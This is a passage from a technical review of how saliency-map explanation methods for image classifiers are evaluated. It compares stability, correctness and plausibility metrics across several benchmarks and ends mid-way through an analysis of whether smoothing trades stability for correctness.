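No real method ranks first on every metric. Grad-CAM is the most stable by LIP, and SmoothGrad is the most correct by deletion. The plain gradient leads on average drop and average increase, and ties with Integrated Gradients for first on CLE. ML-FEM, part of which was trained on gaze density maps, is the most plausible by both gaze metrics. The tenth metric, average gain, is 0.00 for all nine explanations.

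Several metrics give the dummies undeservedly good scores. Both dummies get a perfect LIP because their maps never change, and Fake-CAM also gets a perfect average drop. The central blob correlates better with people's gaze than five of the seven real methods, but it comes last by SIM. Fake-CAM, which is nearly flat, ties with Grad-CAM on SIM, so SIM scores flat maps leniently on real photographs too.

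Fake-CAM's apparent failure on the deletion test may not mean much, because almost all its pixels tie for the highest importance, which leaves the order of removal undefined. When half the pixels were supposed to be removed, Fake-CAM's images were a distance of only 1,882 from the originals, compared with about 39,000 for most real methods. That is equivalent to blacking out about 70 mid-grey pixels instead of 33,000. The class score probably stayed high because almost nothing had been removed.

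LIP is also hard to interpret for SmoothGrad, which adds random noise. Unless the tester reuses the same noise, two runs on the same photograph give different maps. LIP divides the difference between two maps by the distance between their images, which is sometimes tiny for the adversarial copies. Part of the 38.77 may therefore come from SmoothGrad's randomness.

### How the rankings compare

Xu-Darme and colleagues averaged each metric over the 50 photographs and compared the resulting rankings of the seven real methods, using Spearman's coefficient and uniform copies. LSS, CLE and LRC ranked the methods identically, so they share a row and a column here:

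| | LIP | LSS, CLE and LRC | Deletion | Average drop | Average increase | Gaze correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS, CLE and LRC | 0.82 | | | | | |
| Deletion | 0.04 | 0.43 | | | | |
| Average drop | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.71 | | | |
| Average increase | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.96 | | |
| Gaze correlation | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.79 | −0.86 | |
| Gaze SIM | −0.50 | −0.21 | 0.29 | −0.11 | −0.29 | 0.61 |

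The correctness metrics agree moderately. All the coefficients between them are positive, and apart from the perfect agreement between CLE and LRC, they range from 0.43 to 0.96. The 0.96 is between average drop and average increase, which is unsurprising because both use the same masked images. The deletion results apply only when deleted pixels are replaced with black, and Picard and colleagues found that changing the replacement value can reorder the methods. Rankings of averages can also miss disagreement about individual photographs, and Tomsett and colleagues found most disagreement at that level.

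LIP has almost no relation to deletion. Its average coefficient with the six correctness metrics is 0.49, compared with 0.73 for LSS, and Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that LSS seems to link stability and correctness. But both averages include CLE and LRC, which use the same surrogate as LSS. Without those two metrics, the averages fall to 0.33 for LIP and 0.59 for LSS.

### Is plausibility unrelated to the rest?

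Xu-Darme and colleagues describe the two plausibility metrics as "very uncorrelated" to all the others. That fits SIM fairly well, but not the gaze correlation. Its coefficients of −0.86 with average increase and −0.79 with average drop both exceed in magnitude the 0.7 they treat as strong. The methods whose maps look most like human gaze tend to score worst on these two correctness metrics.

Average drop may not have tested the gradient-based methods properly, so we shouldn't conclude that plausible maps are generally incorrect. Photographs with half their pixels blacked out were about 39,000 from the originals, which implies that a completely black photograph would be about 55,000 away. The masked photographs for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation were only 27,000 to 31,000 from the originals, about the same distance as if the whole photograph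 had been dimmed to half its brightness.

A likely reason is that these four methods can produce both positive and negative values, most of them close to zero. Stretching such a map to run from 0 to 1 puts most pixels near 0.5, so the mask dims the whole image and hides very little. A classifier can usually still recognise a dimmed photograph, which would explain why all four have an average drop of 0.04 or less. The coarse maps of Grad-CAM, FEM and ML-FEM hide large areas, and they get worse scores. This is an inference from the distances, but if it is right, the two strong negative coefficients depend partly on how the test handles negative values.

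The shape of the maps probably matters too. A gaze density map consists of smooth blobs, so a coarse map has an advantage over one made of scattered dots, even if both mark the same object.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers seems to contradict the negative coefficients. When Zhukov and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to photographs, LIP and the gaze correlation rose and fell together for each method. For photographs that kept their label, the coefficients between the two measures were 0.73 for FEM, 0.73 for ML-FEM and 0.55 for Grad-CAM. They concluded that LIP could be used in place of gaze data where none exists.

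But Zhukov and colleagues treat a high LIP as good, although by their formula a high LIP means that the map changes a lot. A positive coefficient between LIP and the gaze correlation therefore means that less stable maps were more plausible. Xu-Darme and colleagues' −0.29, with the signs already flipped, points in the same direction. Neither result supports using LIP as a substitute for gaze data. In the noise experiment, LIP and the gaze correlation may fall together just because more noise increases the distance LIP divides by and also makes the map less like the gaze map.

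### Seven methods and four ties

Seven methods is a small sample for comparing metrics. The ten metrics form 45 pairs, so about two should have p-values below the usual 5% threshold by chance. Nine do, but they come from two groups of related metrics, so they aren't nine separate findings. Six are the pairs among LSS, CLE, LRC and LIP, and the other three are the pairs among average drop, average increase and the gaze correlation.

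Rounding hides a further weakness. Four of the seven methods have an LSS of 0.00 on uniform copies: Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their order depends on differences in the third decimal or beyond, far too small to matter to anyone choosing a method. The published coefficients fit only one order, with the plain gradient first, then Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Other orders would give very different results:

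| Pair | Published | Range over all orders of the four | Counting the four as tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS and LIP | 0.82 | 0.46 to 0.93 | 0.77 |
| LSS and deletion | 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.86 | 0.63 |

Average gain is 0.00 for every method, yet its published coefficients with deletion, average drop and the surrogate metrics are all 0.75.

The same problem affects a test of how much each metric depends on the choice of copies. Xu-Darme and colleagues correlated the methods' average scores on uniform copies with those on adversarial copies. They got 0.68 for LIP and 0.83 for LSS, and call LSS significantly more robust. But they used the Pearson correlation here, which depends heavily on extreme values, and FEM and guided backpropagation score far worse than the other methods on LSS with both kinds of copies. The advantage of LSS almost disappears with Spearman's coefficient, which they used for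 the other comparisons. LIP then gets 0.75 and LSS gets between 0.75 and 0.79, depending on how we order Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which tie at 0.59.

### Three metrics with one surrogate

The perfect agreement between LSS and CLE isn't independent evidence that stable methods are correct, because both measure the same kind of error. The map at x can be used to predict the score at x′, and the map at x′ to predict the score at x. Each prediction has an error of the kind CLE averages. The numerator of LSS is at most the average of these two errors, so a method with low CLE errors at both images automatically gets a low LSS.

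The surrogate also favours maps whose values are slopes. Suppose a classifier has one input, x = 0.5, and its score is S = 2x. The gradient is 2, while Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 gives 1, the input's exact contribution to the score. If x rises by 0.1, the score rises by 0.2. The surrogate predicts this correctly with the gradient, but with Integrated Gradients it predicts a rise of only 0.1. Both maps are correct but measure different things, so Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of map separately.

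### What would an all-zero map score?

Xu-Darme and colleagues present LSS as a metric that the dummy methods Fake-CAM and CB-CAM can't score well on. Their short derivation for constant maps shows only that the absolute difference between the surrogates is at least zero, which is always true. Their experiment is better evidence, since both dummies score poorly. However, Fake-CAM has large values, and a dummy with small values might score better.

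Other metrics have the same problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a map of zeros gets the best possible score for complexity, a metric that gives better scores to maps with less in them. Poppi and colleagues had combined average drop, complexity and a third metric into one score, on which Fake-CAM gets 0.01 out of 100. The 2026 paper found another trivial map that scores well on the combined score too.

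For the surrogate metrics, we can work out the result for an all-zero map directly. Every term in the sum vanishes, so the surrogate predicts the constant g(x) everywhere. The three metrics become

CLE = mean of |g(x′) − g(x)|

LRC = mean of |g(x′) − g(x)| / (|g(x′) − g(x)| + η²)

LSS = max of |g(x′) − g(x)| / ‖x′ − x‖

All three metrics now depend only on the classifier. LSS, for example, is the steepest slope of the classifier's score near x. If that score hardly changes nearby, a map with no information gets a nearly perfect result on CLE and LSS. Plumb and colleagues' zero-weight explanation fails their metric only if the classifier's output changes enough within the neighbourhood.

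Xu-Darme and colleagues note that Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad have similar scores on every metric except deletion and average drop, but the two methods also differ on the gaze metrics and on LIP, where their scores differ by a factor of about 300 on uniform copies. On the surrogate metrics, their scores are identical to two decimals. On adversarial copies, both have an LSS of 0.59, a CLE of 0.15 and an LRC of 0.10, with matching standard deviations. Two such different methods are unlikely to make the same errors by chance. The scores may match because both surrogates predict almost no change, which would give both methods the score of an all-zero map.

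This is an inference, because Xu-Darme and colleagues didn't test an all-zero map. SmoothGrad's maps can't be all zero, because its LIP would then be 0 as well. But a map with substantial values can predict almost no change if the positive and negative terms cancel. Grad-CAM gives neighbouring pixels nearly the same value, while an adversarial change typically raises some of them and lowers others, so the terms largely cancel. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies with far more noise than the test uses, so its map may be largely unrelated to such fine changes.

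If the inference is right, a map needs a CLE below 0.15 on adversarial copies to do better than an empty map. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients both score 0.11, about a quarter lower. ML-FEM (0.16), guided backpropagation (0.18) and FEM (0.30) do worse than an empty map, and FEM scores about the same as the central blob (0.31).

These poor scores may reflect the size of the maps' values more than their content. FEM's final map is normalised, so its values have no fixed relation to the class score. Dividing Fake-CAM's values by 1,000 would leave the picture looking the same but shrink the change it predicts by the same factor. Its CLE on uniform copies would then drop from 1.55 to nearly zero, about as good as the best real methods.

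Yeh and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each map by the factor that gives it the lowest infidelity before they compare methods. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) includes the same step to make methods comparable. Because the factor can be zero, no rescaled map can have a higher infidelity than an all-zero map, and the comparison shows only how much each map improves on that. Xu-Darme and colleagues don't mention rescaling.

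A further problem with LRC is that η² must be close to 1, although Xu-Darme and colleagues describe η as small. On uniform copies, LRC equals CLE to two decimals for all nine explanations, including Fake-CAM's 1.55, so LRC's denominator must be about 1. The classifier's score barely changes on these copies, so nearly all of the denominator must come from η². The adversarial results are also consistent with an η² of 1. If the score changes by 0.15 on average, an all-zero map should then have an LRC of at most 0.13, and Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad have 0.10.

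With a constant that large, LRC hardly corrects for the classifier's instability and is nearly the same metric as CLE. If the constant were very small, an all-zero map would score about 1 wherever the classifier's score changes noticeably, so a value below 1 would mean that a map predicts better than an all-zero one. But on the uniform copies, where the classifier's score hardly changes, the metric would then divide by almost zero.

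### Two questions left open

Xu-Darme and colleagues end their discussion with two questions, the first being how to choose the best metric when nobody has formally defined a correct or stable explanation. Shanklin and colleagues were still working on this question for correctness in November 2026. Their framework helps explain why the surrogate metrics and deletion disagree. CLE, like infidelity, treats the map's values as predictions, while deletion uses only their order. Multiplying a map by ten therefore changes its CLE but not its deletion score. Before choosing between these metrics, a tester has to decide whether the map's values are meant as predictions or only as a ranking of the pixels.

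ML-FEM ranks first on both gaze metrics but fifth or sixth out of seven on deletion, average drop, average increase and CLE. The plain gradient ranks first or joint first on three of those four metrics but sixth on gaze correlation. If no method has all the desired properties, users have to compromise, and Xu-Darme and colleagues don't propose a rule for how much correctness to give up for a more plausible map.

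## Do larger and newer comparisons find the same disagreement?

Xu-Darme and colleagues ranked only seven methods on one network. A larger comparison can answer any of three separate questions: whether metrics of the same property agree, whether metrics of different properties agree, and whether a ranking of methods holds on other networks and datasets.

### Fourteen metrics and three dummies

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) scored nine attribution methods and three dummy explanations: random noise, an edge detector and a Gaussian blob in the middle of the image. It used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50. Of the fourteen metrics, six measured correctness, three measured stability and none measured plausibility. Another three measured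 complexity, meaning how widely a map spreads its importance, and the other two checked whether the map changes when the tester randomises the network's weights or explains a different class.

They averaged each metric over the images and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient. Outside the correctness group, metrics of the same property often agreed:

| Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
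|---|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Two complexity metrics | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Two randomisation metrics | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The metrics in the first pair differ only in whether they use the largest or the average change in the map, so their agreement is unsurprising. No pair of correctness metrics correlated significantly on all three combinations of network and dataset. Faithfulness correlation and the closely related faithfulness estimate correlated at 0.82 and 0.73 on ImageNet. Deletion and a version of it that removes whole patches correlated at 0.79, but only on CIFAR-10.

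The dummies seem to be included in these coefficients. The nine real methods form 36 pairs, so without ties the two highest possible values are 1.00 and 0.94, and 0.97 can't occur. With the dummies there are twelve maps, which form 66 pairs, and a single disagreement gives 0.97. Including dummies can inflate agreement, because the constant blob automatically gets a perfect score on both max- and average-sensitivity. But even if every disagreement were between real methods, the coefficient between those two metrics would still be at least 0.78 for the nine real methods.

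No correlation between metrics of different properties was significant on both ImageNet networks. Stassin and colleagues take this as a sign that the properties are distinct, but their test was strict. After correction for the 91 pairs that fourteen metrics form, a correlation across twelve maps has to reach about 0.73 to be significant, so the test would usually miss a real correlation of 0.6.

Several metrics ranked the dummies undeservedly high. On ResNet-50, both versions of deletion ranked random noise highly. Another correctness metric, which checks whether the class probability rises as the tester adds increasingly important pixels, ranked the blob best or worst depending on the dataset. No correctness metric consistently ranked all three dummies low. Random noise also did well on the randomisation metrics because it produces a different map every time.

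Among the stability metrics, max- and average-sensitivity ranked the constant blob first, as their definitions require. LIP ranked the edge detector among the best methods, which Stassin and colleagues consider inconsistent with its purpose. However, LIP gives better scores to explanations that change at most in a fixed proportion to the change in the image, and edge strength has this property.

### Agreement on individual images

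*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* examines whether metrics agree about which images a method explains well. Two metrics can disagree about this even when they rank methods similarly on average. The study covers 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, from 28-by-28-pixel digits to ImageNet photographs, with 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. All of its metrics except max-sensitivity concern correctness. For each pair of metrics, the study correlated the scores across images for each method, then averaged the coefficients over the methods. Most of the correlations were low.

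Some correlations were strongly negative, particularly between versions of a metric that remove the most relevant pixels first and versions that remove the least relevant first. Low scores are good in the first version and high scores in the second, so the raw scores move in opposite directions when the two versions agree, and the negative correlation doesn't indicate a trade-off. The study therefore treats these pairs as largely redundant and suggests computing only one of the two.

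It also provides direct evidence that the metrics are noisy. Its Sensitivity-n metric, which is calculated in the same way as faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of pixels. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so a hundred random sets are a tiny sample of the possible ones. The study therefore also divided each image into about a hundred segments and removed random sets of those. It computed both versions of the metric 100 times on the same images, and on the large photographs the segment version varied much less relative to its average.

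### Two groups of stability metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, an even larger benchmark. It applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to photographs, medical volumes and three-dimensional point clouds. For each kind of data, it uses three datasets and three networks, including one transformer. Some methods don't apply everywhere, which leaves 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 inputs. Eleven metrics measure correctness, six measure stability and three measure complexity. LATEC leaves out localisation metrics because they need annotated boxes, so it doesn't measure plausibility.

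Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics of the same property rank a given method more consistently than random rankings would. For images, the rankings were more consistent than random in most cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, three methods that estimate Shapley values. For four other methods, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, this was true in only about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

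In LATEC's published ranks for images, the stability metrics also fall into two groups whose rankings are almost unrelated. LIP and max-sensitivity rank the 17 methods almost identically, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.94. Agarwal and colleagues' three relative metrics agree even more closely, at 0.99 or above. But the coefficient with relative output stability, one of those three, is −0.05 for LIP and 0.00 for max-sensitivity. Whether a method counts as stable therefore depends almost entirely on which group the tester picks a metric from.

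The shape of the maps probably explains much of this. The five methods with the most concentrated maps are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and guided backpropagation. They rank between 1st and 6th on LIP and between 11th and 15th on relative output stability. A concentrated map contains many values near zero. These add little to the absolute change that LIP measures, but the relative metrics divide by the original values, so a tiny change in a near-zero value can count as a very large one.

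This affects LATEC's main recommendation, Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference images. Klein and colleagues report that it ranks near the top for both correctness and stability. On images, its stability result comes from ranking first on all three relative metrics, but it ranks ninth on LIP and seventh on max-sensitivity.

A similar effect occurs with correctness metrics. Occlusion, which hides square regions, ranks high on a metric that also replaces regions but low on metrics that remove individual pixels. *NObSP* (2026) uses region deletion instead of pixel deletion for coarse maps like Grad-CAM's and concludes that no single metric is neutral between types of attribution method. LATEC also found negative correlations between the usual pixel-removal metrics and ROAD, which fills removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours to keep the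 image from looking strange. One of these metrics may be wrong, or they may measure different things, but the correlation alone can't show which.

### A benchmark with eight networks

The newest of these comparisons, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), includes localisation. It applied 13 attribution methods to eight pretrained networks, or backbones, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer, in which every image patch exchanges information with every other. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S restrict or compress this exchange, and MobileViT-v2 combines it with convolutions. EfficientViT, tested in two sizes, replaces it with linear attention, a form that needs less computation.

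The team drew a box around the object in each photograph and used the boxes for the pointing game. On ResNet-50, eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92. But the boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. A compact map that peaks near the middle is almost certain to score a hit, so the game can hardly distinguish between good methods.

The energy-based version is stricter. The team used the object's exact outline instead of a box, and a random map would score 0.18. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which repeatedly adds noise to the image and measures how much each pixel's gradient varies.

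| Backbone | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, energy-based | VarGrad, pointing game | VarGrad, energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
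| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60, and no method exceeds 0.60 on any backbone. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones. The energy-based scores cover only six methods because the masking methods take too long to run. These scores also depend on a map's background, since faint values spread over a large area can add up to a lot of importance outside the object.

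Attention rollout shows that an explanation method can be stable but localise poorly. It multiplies a transformer's attention matrices, which record how much each patch draws on the others, from the first layer to the last. It uses no gradients and does not depend on the class being explained. Nishankar and colleagues could apply it only to ViT-B/16, where it had the best max-sensitivity of all methods at 0.09, compared with 0.19 for RISE, the next best, and 2.69 for the plain gradient. Its maps are almost flat, so little in them can change. But its pointing-game score was 0.64, barely above that of a random point, and its faithfulness estimate of −0.12 was the lowest on that backbone.

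### Chance results and a possible shortage of images

The benchmark's other correctness metric, faithfulness correlation, was useless in this setup. For each image, the team removed only 20 random sets of 224 pixels, each less than half a percent of the image. The average scores for all methods and backbones were between −0.07 and 0.09. Correlations between unrelated lists of 20 numbers have a standard deviation of 0.23, and the published standard deviations for individual images are 0.22 to 0.25, so the scores look like chance. Nishankar and colleagues also conclude that the metric can't rank methods in this configuration, but caution that other settings might work better.

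The averages are further from zero than chance would explain. Over 1,000 images, chance should make them vary by only about 0.007, but on five backbones (PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and the two EfficientViTs) they are typically 0.036 from zero, which is close to the 0.033 expected for 50 images.

The pointing-game scores also suggest a sample of 50 images. Each hit would then be worth 0.02, so every score would be an even number of hundredths, such as 0.88 or 0.92. With 1,000 images, about half of the rounded scores should be odd, but 53 of the 55 scores on these five backbones are even. Many of the published scores probably come from a pilot run with 50 images, although the paper says that every metric covers all 1,000.

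If so, a score of 0.90 has a margin of error of about ±0.08. On MobileViT-v2, nine of the eleven methods score between 0.88 and 0.92, so their order is not meaningful. The values for GradientSHAP, another name for Expected Gradients, also need caution. On the seven backbones other than ResNet-50, all 14 of its max-sensitivity and complexity scores have a zero in the third decimal place, which is very unlikely for measured averages.

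Some max-sensitivity averages depend on a few extreme images. In a separate run on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.0 on ViT-B/16 but an average of 18.1, because some images scored far higher, up to 523. Grad-CAM++ weights its feature maps by a ratio of higher derivatives, which can become very large when its denominator is close to zero. Scores also varied with the software setup. Plain Grad-CAM averaged 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main run but 0.27 in the separate run, which used a different implementation and layer.

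### Do rankings carry over to other networks?

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the eleven methods that work on every backbone by their pointing-game scores and compared the rankings for each pair of backbones. The average Spearman coefficient was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT it was 0.17. They conclude that rankings found on convolutional networks don't reliably transfer to transformers.

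They also ran a Friedman test for each metric, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others across the backbones. This is closely related to the transfer question, because methods can only rank consistently if the backbones' rankings resemble each other. For k methods and N backbones, the average Spearman coefficient follows from the test statistic χ² (exactly if there are no ties):

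average coefficient = (χ²/(k − 1) − 1)/(N − 1)

For the pointing game, χ² is 34.6, which gives (3.46 − 1)/7 = 0.35, the published value. The same formula gives the transfer of the other rankings:

| Metric | Average coefficient between backbones | p-value of the Friedman test |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity (sparseness) | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Pointing game | 0.35 | below 0.001 |
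| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| Faithfulness correlation | −0.02 | 0.57 |

After correction for testing five metrics, the p-value for the faithfulness estimate rises to 0.055, which Nishankar and colleagues treat as inconclusive. The tests are also too weak to distinguish most individual methods. Two methods must differ by 5.34 places in average rank, about half the length of the ranking, for the difference to be significant. In the pointing game, the best method, SmoothGrad, reliably beats only the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input.

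Klein and colleagues report in LATEC that rankings usually generalise well across datasets and networks within one kind of data, which seems to contradict these results. However, they name two exceptions, LRP and the Grad-CAM family, and the Grad-CAM family also causes much of the disagreement in the newer benchmark. Removing Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ from the pointing-game rankings raises the average coefficient from 0.35 to about 0.6 for the remaining nine methods. The true figure may be higher, since some of these rankings are probably based on few images and contain many near-ties.

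Grad-CAM depends on the deepest feature maps having high values where the object is. In EfficientViT, every location in these maps draws on the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues found on 20 images that EfficientViT's features varied only about half as much from place to place as Swin's, so Grad-CAM's peak often lands on the background. The same weakness appears in Grad-CAM's stability on EfficientViT. Grad-CAM led the FASS benchmark and has the best max-sensitivity on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, but it ranks tenth of eleven on both EfficientViTs.

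Rankings of explanation methods seem to transfer better between similar datasets. LATEC found only minor differences between its three image datasets. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* also found fairly similar results across its three sets of large photographs, but different results on small images. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than the faster DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of the images by most metrics. The two methods differed little on CIFAR-10, and DeepLIFT usually scored better on handwritten digits. A developer can therefore use a ranking from a similar dataset with some confidence, but should check any Grad-CAM variant on the network in question.

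### Do good scores on one property go with good scores on another?

Nishankar and colleagues did not correlate their metrics with each other, but their published scores allow us to do so. The table below compares how three of the metrics rank the same eleven methods on each backbone, with signs flipped where needed so that a positive coefficient always means agreement. The pointing game is the proxy for plausibility.

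| Pair of metrics | Average over eight backbones | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game and max-sensitivity | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Faithfulness estimate and max-sensitivity | 0.27 | −0.39 | 0.71 |
| Pointing game and faithfulness estimate | −0.28 | −0.90 | 0.60 |

Methods that find the object tend to be more stable, and the coefficient is positive on all eight backbones. The energy-based version gives nearly the same average (0.40) for the six methods it covers. The relationship is modest and has clear exceptions, such as attention rollout, which isn't among the eleven methods. Still, it is evidence against a general conflict between stability and localisation.

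The coefficient between the pointing game and the faithfulness estimate is negative on six backbones. On PVT-v2 it is −0.90, far beyond the magnitude of about 0.62 required for significance at the 5% level with eleven methods. SmoothGrad is the best method there by the pointing game and the worst by the faithfulness estimate, and the plain gradient is the reverse. This resembles Xu-Darme and colleagues' finding that maps similar to human gaze did badly on average drop and average increase. But on the smaller EfficientViT the coefficient is +0.60. If maps that find the object were generally less correct, the sign should be the same across networks, unless the networks differ greatly in how much they rely on the background. The faithfulness estimate also ranks methods so differently from one backbone to the next that the reversals may reflect the metric more than the maps.

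Better localisation is not evidence that an explanation is more correct. Akter et al. (2026) make this point about tumour scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, since a classifier can be accurate without relying mainly on the tumour. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also report localisation and correctness separately and don't substitute one for the other.

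### What a missing correlation can mean

A correlation near zero can mean that two properties really are independent. It can also mean that at least one of the metrics is too noisy. If a metric's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't noise, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of metric 1 × reliability of metric 2)

Two properties with a true correlation of 0.8 would have an observed correlation of 0.4 if the metrics used to measure them each had a reliability of 0.5. A metric with no reliability, such as faithfulness correlation in the newest benchmark, will be uncorrelated with everything. Using more images reduces noise from the choice of images or from random sampling, but it doesn't help if a metric is consistently affected by something irrelevant, such as how concentrated the map is.

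Noise probably affects correctness metrics the most. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) tested ten metrics on satellite and aerial images by checking how they respond to minor and to disruptive changes. Stability and randomisation metrics were more reliable than correctness and localisation metrics. Removal tests work poorly on such images. In one example, blacking out part of a field raised the network's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99, because plenty of field remained visible. Localisation metrics also work poorly on these images, because almost any map will overlap a field that fills most of the picture.

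The number of methods is a separate limit, and using more images doesn't remove it. To be significant at the 5% level, a Spearman coefficient has to reach about 0.79 with Xu-Darme and colleagues' seven methods and about 0.5 with LATEC's 17. The effective number of methods is smaller, because many are variants of one another. Klein and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the gradient multiplied by the input get very similar ranks, so the three together add little more information than one alone.

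The evidence therefore doesn't show that stability and correctness are independent. Stassin and colleagues could have missed a moderate correlation, and the weak positive correlation in the newest benchmark is based on a poor correctness metric. But random noise can't explain the near-zero correlation between LATEC's two groups of stability metrics, because each group is highly consistent internally. The two groups measure different things, although both are called stability.

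None of these comparisons found a consistent negative correlation between stability and correctness, which a trade-off should produce. A trade-off could still exist within each method. A crude method can be both unstable and incorrect while a better one is neither, which gives a positive correlation across methods. Yet each might lose correctness if its developer smoothed its maps further. Testing for this requires varying one setting of one method, such as the noise level in SmoothGrad, and measuring both properties at each value.

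## Does making an explanation more stable make it less correct?

Several teams have smoothed one method's maps by different amounts, mostly with SmoothGrad, and measured how stability and correctness change. Some found that smoothing makes the maps less correct, while others found the opposite. They disagree mostly because they define correctness differently.

### How much a correct map has to change

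The correct maps of two similar images sometimes differ sharply, as in the kinked classifier example. A method that gives both images nearly the same map is then wrong about at least one of them, which is the basic argument for a trade-off between stability and correctness.

The triangle inequality puts a number on this. Let D be the distance between the correct maps for the two images, under whatever definition of correctness the tester has chosen. Let d be the distance between the maps that the method returns, and let e and e′ be the distances of those two maps from the correct ones. Then

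e + e′ ≥ |d − D|

If the gradient is the correct map, the correct maps for the two points of the kinked classifier g = max(3x₁, 3x₂) are D = 4.24 apart. A method that gives both points the same map (d = 0) therefore has errors that add up to at least 4.24. If the correct map consists of Shapley values instead, D is only 0.04, and a method could give both points the same map with an error of 0.02 on each.

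The inequality also implies that if a method's maps differ by more than the correct maps do, the excess is error, and removing it can make the maps both more stable and more correct. For example, LIME and RISE use random masks, so two runs on the same image give different maps even though D is zero. Averaging many runs removes this difference, and the only drawback is the extra computing time. Yeh and colleagues prove a related result for infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts changes in the score. If an explanation is much more sensitive than the function it explains, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby.

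So stability has to cost correctness only when a method's maps change less than the correct maps do.

### Free for robust models, costly for others

*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) gives the best-known argument for a trade-off. Tan and Tian prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without further changes. For other models, they prove that explanations become strictly more robust when the model is composed with a kernel, which replaces the score at each image with a weighted average of the scores around it. They also argue that a more robust explanation can be less faithful with any model, and they prove this for SmoothGrad. Their experiments on six explanation methods and four backbones support the theory.

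SmoothGrad averages the gradients of the classifier's score over many noisy copies of an image. This average equals the gradient of the averaged score, so a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the classifier. The map is more stable than a plain gradient because blurring smooths out abrupt changes in the gradient, but it can be incorrect because the original classifier made the prediction, not the blurred copy.

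By a standard bound, if the class score changes at most L times as fast as the image, an exact SmoothGrad map changes at most L/σ times as fast as the image, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The kinked classifier has L = 3, so noise with σ = 0.1 keeps LIP at 30 or below, while the plain gradient's LIP has no upper limit. A more robust model has a smaller L and more smoothing means a larger σ, so either one lowers the bound.

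The bound doesn't cover the plain gradient, which can jump at a kink even when the score changes slowly. Fredrikson, Mardziel and Datta (2020) therefore require the model's gradients to change slowly too. The distinction also seems to matter in practice. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a classifier can have one of these kinds of robustness without the other, contrary to the common belief that classifiers robust to adversarial attacks also have robust explanations.

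*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) derived a trade-off between the accuracy and the robustness of saliency maps from a quadratic approximation of the model. Tan and Tian's trade-off came later, although they describe it as the first of its kind.

### A line with a ripple

An invented function with one input shows what smoothing gains and loses:

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(100x)

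The graph of f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) is a straight line with a fine ripple. The ripple is only 0.01 high, but it is steep, so the slope, 1 + cos(100x), swings between 0 and 2. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 multiplies the cosine by e⁻², or about 0.135, so the smoothed slope is 1 + 0.135 cos(100x).

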